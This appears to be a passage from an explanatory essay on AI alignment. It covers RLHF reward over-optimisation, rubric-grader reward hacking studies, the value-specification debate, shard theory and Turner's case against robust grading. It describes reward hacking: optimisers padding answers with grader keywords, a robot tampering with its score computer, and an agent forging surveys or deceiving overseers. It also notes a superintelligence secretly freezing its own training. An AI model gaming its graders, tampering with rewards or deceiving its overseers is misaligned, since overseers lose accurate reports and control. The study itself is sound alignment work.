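Here Rᵢ and Rⱼ are the rewards of the two answers, and β sets how noisy the choices are. If the rewards are 2 and 1 and β is 1, a person picks the better answer 73% of the time. If the gap grows to 3, this rises to 95%. Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The trained model can then score answers that nobody has compared.

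The formula again assumes noisy rationality, this time in a choice between two answers. It allows for random mistakes but not for a consistent preference for the wrong thing. If people reliably prefer the longer answer or the one that flatters them, the reward model will learn to reward length and flattery.

Developers then train the policy to score well on the reward model, usually while limiting how far it moves from the model they started with. They measure this distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability and grows as those probabilities differ more. A simple alternative to training is best-of-N, which samples N answers from the starting model and keeps the one with the highest score. The conventional formula for its KL divergence from the starting model is log N − (N − 1)/N, which gives 0.19 for two samples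 and about 8 for 8,192.

### How far optimisation can go

In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured what happens as this distance grows. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people, trained proxy reward models on its choices, and optimised a policy against the proxies. The gold reward at first rose with the square root of the KL divergence, as Aouad and colleagues recount. Past a certain distance it fell, even though optimisation was still pushing the policy towards higher proxy scores.

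Gao and colleagues varied the amount of comparison data too, but found no clean law for its effect. Aouad and colleagues propose one. In their model, the largest possible gain over the starting policy grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on the KL divergence. The logarithm appears because comparisons help only with choosing among candidates, and the best of many random candidates improves very slowly as their number grows. The formula also suggests where to set the limit. K should grow in line with log M, since a lower limit wastes information and a higher one risks over-optimisation.

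They tested the law with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold reward that best-of-N reached. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, and a straight line in M explained 57.1%. The pattern held when they added enough noise to reverse about a third of the choices.

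If the law holds, more data would help only a little. Doubling the gain that 600 comparisons support would take about 130 billion comparisons. Even this estimate may be optimistic, because the simulated judges made only random errors, with no bias towards length or flattery. Aouad and colleagues also used the gold model to find the best stopping point for each proxy, but developers have no gold model of what people want. The team has not yet tested the law with human judges or a fully trained policy.

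The problem also occurs without a reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes similar declines in direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on the comparisons themselves.

### Written rubrics and model graders

A developer can also list what a good answer should contain, in a rubric, and have a language model grade answers against it. For a medical question, the rubric might require the answer to name the likely causes and say when to go to hospital. The grader marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share of the criteria that the answer meets. People can read and correct a rubric, which they can't do with the weights of a reward model. The same kind of grader can apply constitutions or model specifications, which are longer documents in which developers describe how a model should behave.

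*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a grader's score as true quality plus bias plus random noise. Hacking occurs when training increases the bias. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a case in which an automatic optimiser rewrote an agent's instructions to raise the agent's score. The grader gave heavy weight to certain keywords, and the optimiser eventually made the agent open every explanation with boilerplate full of them.

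The same paper shows how easily developers can overrate a grader. A grader tuned on 15 directories of code matched human labels 80% of the time, but 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 repositories.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much a better grader helps. They trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on medical and science questions, using either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models then marked the same answers against the same rubrics. At each checkpoint, the researchers calculated the share of the training grader's newly credited criteria that all three panel models rejected.

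With the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, so most of the apparent new progress was false by the end of training. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. The two graders made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, but the weak one made about seven times as many. The most common mistake was crediting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion.

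The strong grader's encouraging results reversed when answers were judged without the rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare medical answers from the trained model and the original. The panel chose the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but chose the original's on 78.4% when it did not. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

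The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, and less than 9% to checking that claims were true or that something unwanted was absent. It is much easier to list the facts that belong in an answer than all the ways an answer could mislead. In terms of the floors-and-furniture example, completeness is the floors and accuracy is the furniture. Mahmoud and colleagues caution that the evidence for this explanation is correlational. They also ran each configuration only once, and their judges were models, although the panel agreed with human experts about as well as experts usually agree with each other.

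In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a curve like the one from 2022 when they trained a model on rubrics and tested it on a separate set of medical questions. The training grader's score climbed to 72%, while a stronger grader's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and declined over the remaining 360 steps. In science, the stronger grader's score fell 21.5 points from its peak.

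One proposed remedy is to ignore a random part of each rubric at every training step, so that no single trick earns reward every time. Ignoring about half the criteria reduced the drop in science scores from 21.5 points to 16.4. Late in training, the average score was 57.4% with the remedy and 50.4% without it. But the run without it had peaked at 67.5%, so stopping that run at its peak would have helped more.

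That requires knowing when to stop training. Yang and colleagues used a grader that cost twenty times as much as the one they trained against, so it was affordable only for occasional checks. Mahmoud and colleagues found a cheaper signal. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then compared the probabilities it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. In every run, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. The gap can show when training has stopped helping by the rubric's standard, but not what the rubric omits.

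Other remedies include combining several reward models, and *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing a rubric's defects before training. These experiments mostly used small policies and cheap graders, so the exact figures may not hold for the best current systems. The experiments do show that a more accurate grader removes much of the false credit but does not fix gaps in the rubric.

### Do language models already know what people value?

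The judges that had no rubric could still tell that the trained model's answers had got worse. This fits Barnett's argument in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that language models already supply much of the function that engineers couldn't write by hand. He expected that people would soon be able to "literally just query multimodal GPT-N about whether an outcome is bad or good", where GPT-N is a later version of GPT-4 that handles images as well as text.

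Barnett limited the claim, writing, "I'm not arguing that GPT-4 actually cares about maximizing human value". He also said he was not claiming that MIRI had expected machines to misunderstand people. A year later he restated the argument in terms of behaviour. He recalled that people around 2015 worried that an AI would follow a flawed goal to its literal extreme, and said that language models usually do what the user meant.

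Yudkowsky replied in 2024 that he had always expected a superintelligence to know what people want. For him, the larger argument was about "whether it's easy to make superintelligences end up caring". He separates a system's beliefs from its preferences: a swindler can understand a victim's wishes perfectly and use that knowledge against them. He gave 13,333 bits as an illustrative figure for the information that has to get into the preferences, but added that his essay on wishes took no position on how hard it would be to put it there. Predicting how people would answer a moral question requires only beliefs, so he doesn't think success at it shows that giving a system the right preferences is easy.

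This doesn't fully answer Barnett's claim about specification, since a developer can use a model's verdicts as a reward without the model caring about them. A more direct reply from MIRI's side is that the hard part of specification was always finding something that stays good when a powerful system optimises for it, rather than answering ethical questions as well as an ordinary person. On this view, people's approval of particular cases doesn't provide enough information to identify such a thing. Barnett responded that if ordinary people can identify such things, GPT-4 nearly can too. The answer was that people could do so only with care and indirectly, for example by having the system aim for whatever careful people would conclude after long reflection, and that small errors in a model's imitation of that reflection could lead to very different conclusions. The two sides therefore disagree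 partly about whether "human values" means what people say when asked or what they would endorse after much more thought.

Over-optimisation experiments bear on this disagreement because a grader can agree with people about ordinary answers and still fail on the unusual ones that training finds. The evidence so far is mixed. The strong grader's rate of false credit didn't grow during training, which favours Barnett, but the model it trained still got worse by the judges' own overall standard. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train a model on those overall judgements. Doing so, and having people check the results closely, would be a more direct test. If the peak and decline eventually disappear with better graders, model judgements may be good enough to optimise, but if better graders only delay the decline, MIRI's objection stands.

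Whether models act on what they know is a separate question. A participant who took Barnett's side asked Yudkowsky whether certain observations would contradict his theory. One was a model that is as capable at long computer tasks as a person in the top 1%, can pursue goals for months, follows instructions as intended, and lets people shut it down or change it. Another was a world in which AI systems do much of the scientific research, their work leads to very advanced technology, and people are still alive.

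Those observations would count against a prediction of early disaster, but they wouldn't show why the model behaved well. It might care about what people want, or it might have learned that cooperation earns reward. Both lead to the same actions in ordinary use, so we can rarely tell them apart there. In 2026, some models did things that they had called harmful when asked separately, so a model that judges an action correctly won't necessarily act on that judgment. A more informative test would be to ask a model to judge an action, then put it in a situation where that action would raise its score and it has good reason to believe nobody will check.

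## How does shard theory say reinforcement produces values?

Newborn babies have no idea of friendship or honesty, but most grow up to care about both without anyone writing a reward function for either. "The shard theory of human values", a 2022 essay by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, tries to explain how this happens. It defines a value as any learned influence on decisions that is active in some contexts. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Berkeley research centre where Turner worked, gives the example of someone who sees a friend smile. The smile sets off the brain's reward system, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to visit the friend or telling a joke. The person is then more likely to have such thoughts in similar situations. Many such moments produce a set of learned computations called a shard, in this case a friendship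 shard.

Introducing a 2023 interview with Pope, AXRP host Daniel Filan described shard theory as a view of AI alignment that focuses on the similarities between AI training and human learning within a lifetime. The theory could be wrong about people and still describe artificial networks, which start with less built in. But in *Shard Theory in Nine Theses* (2022), an appraisal from outside the project, Lawrence Chan warns that being wrong about people would badly damage the theory's credibility.

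### Three assumptions about the brain

Pope and Turner assume that most of the brain's circuits are "mostly randomly initialized and not mostly genetically hard-coded". They mean mainly the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which they think holds most of a person's learned concepts. The assumption is about fine wiring; Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher whose picture of the brain strongly influenced shard theory, thinks genes do determine the cortex's large-scale layout. In a reply to *The heritability of human values* (2022), a critique of shard theory by the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller, Byrnes compares the cortex to an untrained image-recognition network. Engineers decide which layers connect to which, but the weights start out random and the network still has to learn its patterns.

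Pope and Turner also assume that the brain learns by predicting its own inputs, which is a form of self-supervised learning. Udell's *Shard Theory* gives the example of guessing what is at the edge of one's vision before looking at it. Any surprise can serve as a training signal, and these signals arrive all the time, whereas rewards are too rare to teach a baby how the world works. By predicting, the baby gradually builds a world model, an internal picture of what exists and what leads to what.

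Finally, they assume that the brain does reinforcement learning. Evolved circuits beneath the cortex respond to simple events, such as sugar touching the tongue, by strengthening the computations that came just before. Udell says these circuits work "blindly". They can detect sugar or a simple visual pattern, but they have no access to what the cortex has learned about lollipops.

### How a taste for juice becomes a value

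Pope and Turner's main example is a baby who comes to value juice. At first the baby has only a few reflexes and an innate reward for sugar. It waves its arms, happens to pull a juice pouch to its mouth, and tastes something sweet. The reward strengthens whatever the brain was just doing, which was roughly "a pouch is in view, so reach for it", so the baby is more likely to reach the next time a pouch appears. This learned reflex requires no plan or concept of juice.

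Meanwhile, the baby learns through prediction that a pouch still exists when it is out of sight. If the pouch is behind the baby and the baby turns round and drinks, the reward strengthens the link between "there is juice behind me" and turning round. The trigger is now a concept in the world model instead of a patch of colour. Chan lists among the theory's main claims that most shards come to depend on concepts, though some remain tied to particular sensations.

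Simple behaviors can also join into longer chains. In Udell's version, the baby cries, a parent brings a red lollipop within reach, and the baby grabs it out of an earlier habit of grabbing red discs. The reward strengthens both the crying and the grabbing.

An older child can plan, for example by imagining a trip to the kitchen and the juice in the fridge. If remembering the taste of juice has often led to plans that end with drinking some, reinforcement will have strengthened the habit of recalling it at the right moment. Shard theorists call this "bidding" for a plan. Another shard, formed when a parent was pleased or cross, may bring to mind a telling-off for drinking juice before dinner, and what the child does depends on both shards.

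The word "bid" suggests more intelligence than the theory requires of shards. Chan explains that a shard normally does no planning of its own and only repeats whatever has successfully influenced the planner before. If thinking of a pouch has never led to juice, the juice shard is no more likely to produce that thought than a random one. Turner estimated that most shards are optimisers only to the extent that a bacterium or a thermostat is.

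As far as Chan could tell, shard theory doesn't specify what form the bids take, how the planner works, how much weight each shard has, or how the bids combine into an action.

### Why the baby wants juice instead of reward

Credit assignment determines which computations a reward strengthens, and it can only strengthen computations that took place. Just before the juice arrived, the baby's brain was dealing with a pouch and a hand. It contained no thought of reward, because a baby has no such concept. The reward therefore strengthens something like "get juice". Similarly, the cleaning robot's REINFORCE update strengthens only the actions the robot took.

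Udell suggests that the brain might follow a crude rule of strengthening whatever has run in the past 30 seconds but wasn't running just before. Such a rule will often strengthen irrelevant activity. As an invented example, suppose a computation gains a point when something pleasant follows it and loses a point when something unpleasant does. If reaching for the pouch leads to juice nine times and a bumped hand once, it scores eight points. If kicking a leg comes before pleasant and unpleasant events equally often, it scores zero. Udell expects accidental movements like the kick to survive only as minor tics.

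By the time people understand reward, they already value other things, and they can use those values to decide which rewards to seek. According to Udell, this is why few people take heroin despite knowing how strongly it acts on the brain's reward circuits. They foresee that the drug would build up a powerful new desire and that everything else they care about would suffer.

Udell calls this behaviour "inexplicable" if people are trying to maximise reward. That is too strong, because a reward-maximiser with some foresight might also refuse heroin, since addiction can ruin a person's health and cut off many later pleasures. A better test is direct electrical stimulation of the brain's reward centres, which AI researchers call wireheading. A commenter on Miller's essay pointed out that millions of people must have heard of it, and that many could afford full-time carers to keep the pleasure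 going for decades. Yet the commenter knew of nobody who had chosen it for recreation, and nearly everyone seems to dislike the idea. Shard theory explains this easily, since wireheading would benefit almost nothing a person already values.

Miller objected that most reward-hacking doesn't require surgery. Billions of people overindulge in things that modern economies sell them, and some become addicted to fentanyl while others never try it. A theory of human values has to explain both why people are tempted and why some resist. Shard theory can do so in outline, because people who have taken a drug have received the reinforcement, while people who haven't are only predicting its effects. But it doesn't predict who will take the first dose. The commenter conceded that the theory would be incomplete until someone described which settings genes can adjust. Turner, too, thinks people care about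 reward for its own sake to some extent, other things being equal.

### From many proxies to bargaining

Udell divides the growth of values into two phases. In the first, the agent is still simple and stumbles into rewards instead of planning for them, and several things that predict reward appear together. A baby's juice, for example, comes with a coloured pouch, a kitchen and a smiling parent. Anything the baby can represent will gain some strength if it helps the baby get a little more reward. The theory therefore predicts that the baby will pick up many proxies for reward, whereas some rival accounts predict only one.

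The second phase begins when the agent can foresee how its choices will affect its own later values. Udell's example is a student who has an offer from a prestigious law school but dislikes their own egotistic streak. Studying there would repeatedly reward the egotism, so the student turns the offer down while their other values still outweigh it. Udell compares this to a negotiation between shards whose interests partly conflict and partly overlap.

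He argues that the standard picture of an agent can't explain the refusal. If the student had a fixed utility function, more money would be useful for almost any goal, and a choice of career couldn't change what the student wants. But the comparison is weak, because an agent that knew its goals could change would also have a reason to protect them. In *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), Byrnes notes that this is the usual expectation for a planning AI, which would want to keep a goal such as curing cancer until it had achieved it. Byrnes thinks people differ, because they often regard changes in their own values as normal and good.

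Udell does not treat shards as a replacement for utility functions. A full utility function ranks every possible world, which is far too much for a brain to represent. Shards are what such a function looks like in an agent with limited memory and computing power. Each shard supplies one term, stated in concepts the agent already has. In symbols, the full ranking U becomes something like

w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + w₃u₃ + …

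where u₁ might score outcomes for friendship and u₂ for juice, and the weights w reflect each shard's influence. With perfect bargaining, the agent's behaviour would roughly maximise this blend, which is why Udell hopes that even a few human values in an AI could secure something for people.

When bargaining is poor, the weights change with the situation. Udell gives the example of someone who carefully avoids bars but binges once inside one. Away from alcohol, the person's other values lead them to avoid anything that would trigger the desire to drink. Seeing a drink activates that desire, which then outweighs the other values. Because the weights depend on context, the sum differs from an ordinary utility function with fixed weights.

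Udell explains moral philosophy in a similar way. People look for a single rule that satisfies each of their values in the situations where that value normally applies. Many rules may do so and still conflict in unfamiliar cases, because nothing in the person's past determines what should happen there. This search resembles the way philosophers test moral theories against intuitions about particular cases, and it might explain why no theory has matched all of those intuitions.

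The balance between shards may also shift over time. According to Chan, shard theory claims that shards that pursue a goal strategically in all contexts will gradually take control. Chan illustrates this with a toy model in which each shard has a score, and a softmax turns the scores into the probability of following each shard. Suppose a desire to work and a desire to play video games both start with a score of 0, so each guides half of a person's decisions. The desire to work leads the person to put the console away, so gaming earns no more reward. If the work score rises to 3 while the gaming score stays at 0, the desire to play guides about 5% of decisions. If the work score reaches 5, that falls to less than 1%. Chan agrees that agents should become more coherent over time, but isn't sure that one shard would take control from another rather than merge with it.

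### What exactly is a shard?

Nobody has formalized this account mathematically. Chan found no very precise definition of a shard and no procedure for identifying an agent's shards, and was unsure how to find a shard in a neural network or by introspection. Chan also felt that the theory didn't fit their own inner experience very well.

Without a definition of "shard", it is hard to know what would count against the theory. Liking juice at breakfast and liking it after sport might be two shards or one. If someone acts out of character, a shard theorist can always suggest that an unfamiliar situation activated an unfamiliar shard. Defenders reply that shards can't explain everything, because they have to come from past reinforcement. That does restrict the theory, but the restriction is only useful if someone can reconstruct the relevant history, and nobody has a full record of a person's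 rewards since birth.

Chan recommended that the shard theorists develop a formal version of the theory, even a very simplified one. Turner later wrote that he had burned out before getting past introductory material. He had also come to think that theoretical progress mattered less than checking whether real systems develop several context-dependent shards at all, so he turned to experiments on trained networks.

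### Could evolution have built the values in?

Turner's *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) argues against the alternative explanation that genes directly specify many values, such as fear of death or love of family. It compares genes to engineers who want an AI to value trees. The trained AI will have some internal representation of trees, but before training the engineers don't know where it will be or what form it will take, so they can't yet write code that reads it. The same problem applies to genes and the concept of death, because that concept forms during a person's life and probably not in a predictable place.

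Turner accepts that genes can wire up reactions to raw sensations. The nerve cells that carry signals from the retina are in predictable places, so a circuit attached to them could detect cute faces and trigger a reward. But he doubts that genes can build a circuit that fires when, and only when, someone is thinking about death, family, social status or cheating on a partner.

Turner doubts that each concept develops in a similar enough place in everyone for an innate circuit to find it by location. He argues that the brains of people born blind are organised very differently, so a circuit that checked the usual place for the concept of a person would miss it in them, and they would lack whatever concern for others the circuit was supposed to produce. He initially gave a 4% chance that genes have access to several interesting mental events of this kind, raised it to 8% after talking to the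 AI researcher Richard Ngo, then lowered it to 3%.

These odds seem too confident, because genes might reach a concept indirectly. One reviewer of Turner's essay objected that the newer parts of the brain learn partly by predicting bodily signals that older parts control. Just thinking about a dangerous-looking stranger with a weapon sets off the old fear response, even though no gene specifies where the brain will store the concept of a weapon. Turner expected some of this but asked for evidence that it extends to abstract concepts.

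Byrnes sketches a possible mechanism in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026). He agrees that learned concepts start out without labels that genes could use, but he proposes that simple visual detectors in the brainstem, together with learning in the amygdala, could attach innate reactions to concepts such as being insulted. If he is right, Turner's argument rules out genes that point directly at a finished concept, but not genes that reliably cause an innate reaction to become attached to one.

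Miller thinks the argument misunderstands evolution. Slightly different genes build a slightly different animal, and selection keeps whatever works, so genes never have to "scan" an adult brain, any more than a finished spine or retina. Jumping spiders, for example, have extra eyes that watch for predators behind them, which Miller regards as a fear of death in physical form. Turner agreed that evolution shapes people to avoid danger and to care about their own group, but his claim was only about how development can produce these results. Babies are born with a blink reflex, as another commenter noted, but not with an abstract fear of death.

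Miller's main evidence comes from twin studies. He cites a meta-analysis of 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins, which found an average heritability of 0.49. Heritability is the share of a trait's variation within a population that is due to genetic differences. For political values it is about 0.4. Miller also reports that the heritability of intelligence rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood. He believes shard theory implies the opposite trend, with genes mattering less as experience accumulates.

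High heritability doesn't show that genes hard-code a trait. Turner points out that mathematical skill seems heritable, although evolution had little reason to build it in. Genes may affect how well certain brain regions learn. A trait can also be built in but have low heritability. Nearly everyone is born with two feet, but the number of feet a person has is hardly heritable because most people who lose one do so through accidents or other environmental causes. Pope said he had always assumed that genes explain about half the variation in a typical trait, including values. Byrnes also thinks it's unsurprising that heritability rises with age. If people differ in what their brains find rewarding, they will gradually discover the ideas and ways of life that suit them, many of which a sheltered child has never encountered.

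Miller also reports that growing up in the same family usually has a negligible effect on how similar people become, which seems harder for shard theory to explain. If childhood rewards form values, one might expect a shared childhood to matter more, since siblings have the same parents, home and rules. Shard theorists could reply that each child has different friends and chance experiences, and critics of Miller's essay noted that studies within one culture can't measure the influences everyone in that culture shares. But if the rewards that siblings share have so little effect, shard theorists need to explain which rewards matter.

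Turner told Miller that they seemed to agree on most points. He also asked how anyone would notice if evolution were unable to build in reactions to abstract concepts, since biologists mostly see the adaptations that succeeded. This is a fair answer to Miller's examples from animal behaviour, but it also means that such examples give little support to Turner's view. Turner doesn't think the mechanism strictly depends on a cortex that learns from scratch, but if the cortex turned out not to learn that way, he would put less weight on the theory and look for other sources of human values.

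### How simple are the innate rewards?

Pope and Turner call the brain's reward circuitry "crude", but Byrnes, who shares most of their assumptions, considers it "complex and intricate". He guesses that describing it would take thousands of lines of simplified code, compared with millions or billions for everything an adult likes and wants. For example, he thinks people learn which things are disgusting, but that an innate system in the brainstem also reacts directly to tastes and smells. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* lists social bonding, mimicry and attraction to certain kinds of mates among the human instincts that guide learning, along with many internal signals that nobody has yet named.

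By 2025 Byrnes considered shard theory an unsatisfying explanation of why people aren't always ruthless in pursuing their goals. He proposes instead that humans have an innate drive he calls Approval Reward. It makes a person feel good or bad according to how someone else seems to feel, and is strongest when the two are paying attention to each other. It generalises to situations where the person only imagines what someone absent would think. Byrnes suspects that it produces reward signals thousands of times a day, and that it leads people to take pride in following rules when nobody is watching.

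Approval Reward could be one of the rewards that build shards, so the two accounts are partly compatible. But they explain inner conflict differently. When someone craves a cigarette and wishes they didn't, Udell sees two sets of learned desires competing. Byrnes thinks the wish not to smoke comes mostly from a sense of which desires one's friends and heroes would admire. That helps explain why people tend to identify with one side of the conflict and regard the other as a mere urge, which bargaining between shards doesn't obviously explain.

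They also disagree about what credit assignment strengthens. Suppose somebody secretly presses a reward button whenever they notice a robot following the rules. On the simplest reading of shard theory, the robot comes to value following the rules, because it was doing so when the reward arrived. Byrnes expects it to want to be noticed following them, and to deceive people when deception works better. If he is right, ordinary human decency depends on an unusual kind of reward that responds to a person's thoughts as well as their actions, and simpler rewards may not reproduce that decency.

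### Does human behaviour support the theory?

Pope and Turner's evidence is mostly that human values depend on context. Many people would ruin their clothes to save a child drowning in front of them, but would give little to save a distant child, even if it cost the same. They argue that seeing a child in trouble activates concerns that developed around people who were physically present. A charity's written appeal has few of the same features, so it activates those concerns more weakly.

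They also discuss Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s, in which an experimenter told volunteers to give another person what seemed to be increasingly severe electric shocks. When the victim was in another room, about 65% of volunteers continued to the maximum shock. This fell to 40% with the victim in the same room, and to 30% when volunteers had to force the victim's hand onto a metal plate. When the experimenter left and gave instructions by telephone, only about 20% obeyed fully. A shard theorist would say that a visible victim activates sympathy, and that an authority figure in the room activates habits of obedience learned from parents and teachers.

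These explanations came after the fact, since the experiments were decades old when Pope and Turner wrote. They still carry some weight, because the results fit badly with a theory in which people are equally obedient everywhere. But other theories fit just as well. Approval Reward, for example, is strongest between people who are paying attention to each other, so it would also make an experimenter in the room harder to defy than one on the telephone. *Shard Theory - is it true for humans?* (2024) observes that shard theory's emphasis on context resembles what psychologists already knew about conditioning. It adds that the theory leaves out top-down influences in the brain, which may make learned values less local than shards are supposed to be.

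A more distinctive prediction would concern people with different histories. For example, someone who grew up taking instructions by telephone from an absent parent should find it harder than most people to defy an experimenter on the telephone. If such differences were large and predictable, shard theory would explain them, whereas general claims about the power of situations would not. Udell agrees that the theory's real aim is to predict learned values in advance, but wrote in 2022 that the attempt would probably fail.

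Udell also admits that the theory has trouble explaining why people get better with age at working out which of their past actions were mistakes, sometimes years later and without any fresh punishment. In shard theory, the circuits that assign credit are simple and innate, and they have no access to an adult's better understanding, so growing wiser shouldn't improve them. Udell speculates that shards may influence what the brain's predictive learning trains on, as when someone tries not to think a certain thought, but he considers this underexplained.

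Byrnes's proposal suggests another answer, though he doesn't offer it for this purpose. A person might realise at 40 that a joke they made at 20 was cruel, imagine how the friend felt, and feel bad about it. If imagined disapproval works as a punishment, it would come while the person was thinking about the joke, so even a crude rule for assigning credit could weaken the habit that led to it.

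## Does the reward have to express the goal?

In December 2022, Alex Turner argued in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two* that the training score doesn't have to describe the goal. On shard theory's account, a child comes to value friendship through many small rewards, none of which describes what friendship is, and Turner argued that AI developers could work in a similar way. He was arguing against a strategy in which developers first find a scoring rule that stays correct even when a very capable agent searches for its errors, which he calls robust grading. They then train the agent on scores from that rule and get it to care only about the rule's output. Turner thinks robust grading is extremely hard and that developers don't need an agent devoted only to its grader.

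### Wanting diamonds or wanting high marks

Robust grading can seem unavoidable because an agent that makes diamonds has to choose between plans, so it needs some way to judge them. The obvious solution is to build a good grader and train the agent to find the plans that the grader scores highest.

Turner thinks this produces an agent with the wrong goal. For example, a grader might estimate how many diamonds a plan will yield. It correctly estimates that opening a mine would yield 1,000 diamonds. Sending the grader a forged geological survey would yield none, but the grader estimates a million. An agent that wants high estimates will forge the survey, while an agent that wants diamonds will open the mine because it knows the survey is false.

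The second agent also judges plans, but only to get diamonds. Turner compares it to someone deciding how to spend an evening. They choose the plan they feel best about, but their goal is to have fun.

Turner is 95% confident that any grader of real-world plans will have errors unrelated to what it is supposed to measure. There are exponentially many possible plans, a superintelligent agent would search through them, and most real tasks have no crisp definition. Even a grader with perfect judgement has to store its score somewhere, and an agent may be able to change the stored number. A penalty for tampering may not help. Suppose the cleaning robot earns 1 point a day for clean floors and loses 1,000 points if it breaks into the computer that holds its score. Once it has broken in, it can award itself 100 points a day. Over ten years, the robot would earn about 364,000 points by tampering,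 even after the penalty, compared with 3,650 by cleaning honestly.

The distinction between the two agents is less clear when an agent can fool itself. Turner had discussed this two months earlier in a training plan, *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022), using friendship as an example. He could look for the plan that his future self would rate highest for time spent with friends, but he doesn't, because he predicts that doing so would lead to daydreaming instead of seeing anyone.

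This explains why an agent wouldn't deceive itself on purpose, but it could still make honest mistakes. One commenter asked how thinking at length about what to do differs from searching for a plan that happens to appeal to you. If an agent considers enough plans, the one it likes best may be one it has badly misjudged. Turner was confident that the two differ, and pointed to essays he had written since. He expected such mistakes to be small, but hadn't worked out a general rule for which plans an agent would decline to examine.

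### Reward as a chisel

Turner next argues that the training score doesn't have to describe the goal. He compares a loss function, a score that training lowers instead of raises, to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue. For example, a trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs might first give it a treat for lifting its front paws. The treat helps the dog learn to stand, even though lifting its paws isn't the trainer's goal.

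Udell makes a similar point about raising children. Parents don't need to design a childhood in which even a genius who pushed every incentive to its limit would turn out well, because children don't search for whatever behaviour earns the most praise. It is fine to encourage things in a five-year-old that would be alarming in an adult who took them to the extreme.

Turner doesn't claim that thinking of training as maximising reward is always wrong. He reports that the AI researcher Rohin Shah compares this view to Newtonian mechanics. In Shah's comparison, seeing reward as a series of updates is like quantum mechanics, which is more accurate but harder to use. For chess, Turner would simply reward winning, because a program can check the result and the whole board is visible. He agrees that developers should generally reward good behaviour and penalise bad behaviour. He only denies that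 the reward function must give sensible scores in situations far outside those the agent meets in training.

Developers should be most careful with the rewards they give early and in the middle of training, when people can still follow what the agent is doing. Turner argues that a superintelligent AI could secretly set its own learning rate to zero, so by then it would hardly matter how anyone scored its plans.

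But shaping has its own risks. In the Hungry Thirsty experiment, even experts who added rewards to guide their agents often got them wrong. One reader of Turner's essay agreed that robust grading is hopeless and that reward only shapes an agent, but concluded that this makes alignment harder, because developers have even less control over what they get. Turner accepts that people can control a reward function much better than they can control an agent's values. His approach avoids a requirement that may be impossible to meet, but it depends on predicting how training will generalise. He calls this "the bottleneck hard problem", and no science of it existed when he wrote.

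### Does the agent have to care about only one thing?

In the final step, the agent adopts the scoring rule as its only goal. Christiano described a system that does no optimising beyond its objective, and Turner asks why such a system should have no other aims. People care about many things, and he expects trained AI systems to as well. He thinks there is an 80% chance that it is very hard to train an agent that would, after reflection, maximise only one familiar quantity, such as diamonds or reward.

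His main evidence comes from humans. A soldier throws himself on a grenade because past rewards made him care about his friends, not because he is trying to trigger his brain's reward circuits. In terms of inner and outer alignment, his loyalty is an inner alignment failure, because he pursues something other than what his reward circuitry measures. Turner and Pope conclude that the only process known to have produced human values is a failure of inner alignment, so researchers who try to prevent all such failures are ruling out the one method that has worked.

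This is a good reason to study the method, but weak evidence that it will work for AI. Turner estimates the evidence at about one bit, enough to double the odds against the inner/outer approach. Someone who had given that approach an even chance of being right would lower the chance to one in three.

### How much of the dispute is about words?

Hubinger, who helped coin the terms "outer alignment" and "inner alignment", has said that their biggest flaw is assuming that developers will first look for a loss function that is itself aligned and then train a model to optimise it. He gave Turner a looser definition in private, under which training succeeds if the model ends up with the goal that the reward function describes.

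Turner tested this definition with the example of an agent that runs through mazes to reach gold coins. He watches through one-way glass and presses a reward button whenever the agent seems to have reached a coin honestly. A clever agent could fool him by putting a video display behind the glass. But if training produces an agent that cares about gold coins, it has no reason to fool him, and the flaw in the grading does no harm. Turner thinks this version is compatible with some shard theory stories. In a dialogue that Hubinger called a reasonable representation of his views, Hubinger's side agrees but says developers should still worry about such flaws, because they need enough good reward data to rule out an agent that wants silver coins or has learned to deceive. This leaves the practical question of how carefully people have to grade.

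Christiano also told Turner that the reward doesn't have to match human preferences exactly. In the situations the agent can reach, the reward only has to track them closely enough that the agent can't predict where the two will differ. That is still hard to achieve if the agent is much smarter than the people designing the reward.

Turner disagrees in substance with another researcher, Daniel Ziegler. Ziegler wants people to be able to grade every training situation that the AI can understand, and wants the AI to avoid catastrophic decisions in every situation it meets once deployed. Turner thinks both guarantees are too demanding and that pursuing them could do damage. He imagines an AI that already cares about people. To test it, trainers invent a case in which someone is dying outside the lab and there is no time to ask permission to leave. The AI goes to help, and the trainers penalise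 it for leaving. The penalty is meant to teach the AI to stay put, but it may also teach it to care less about dying strangers.

### Why has nobody specified even a strawberry?

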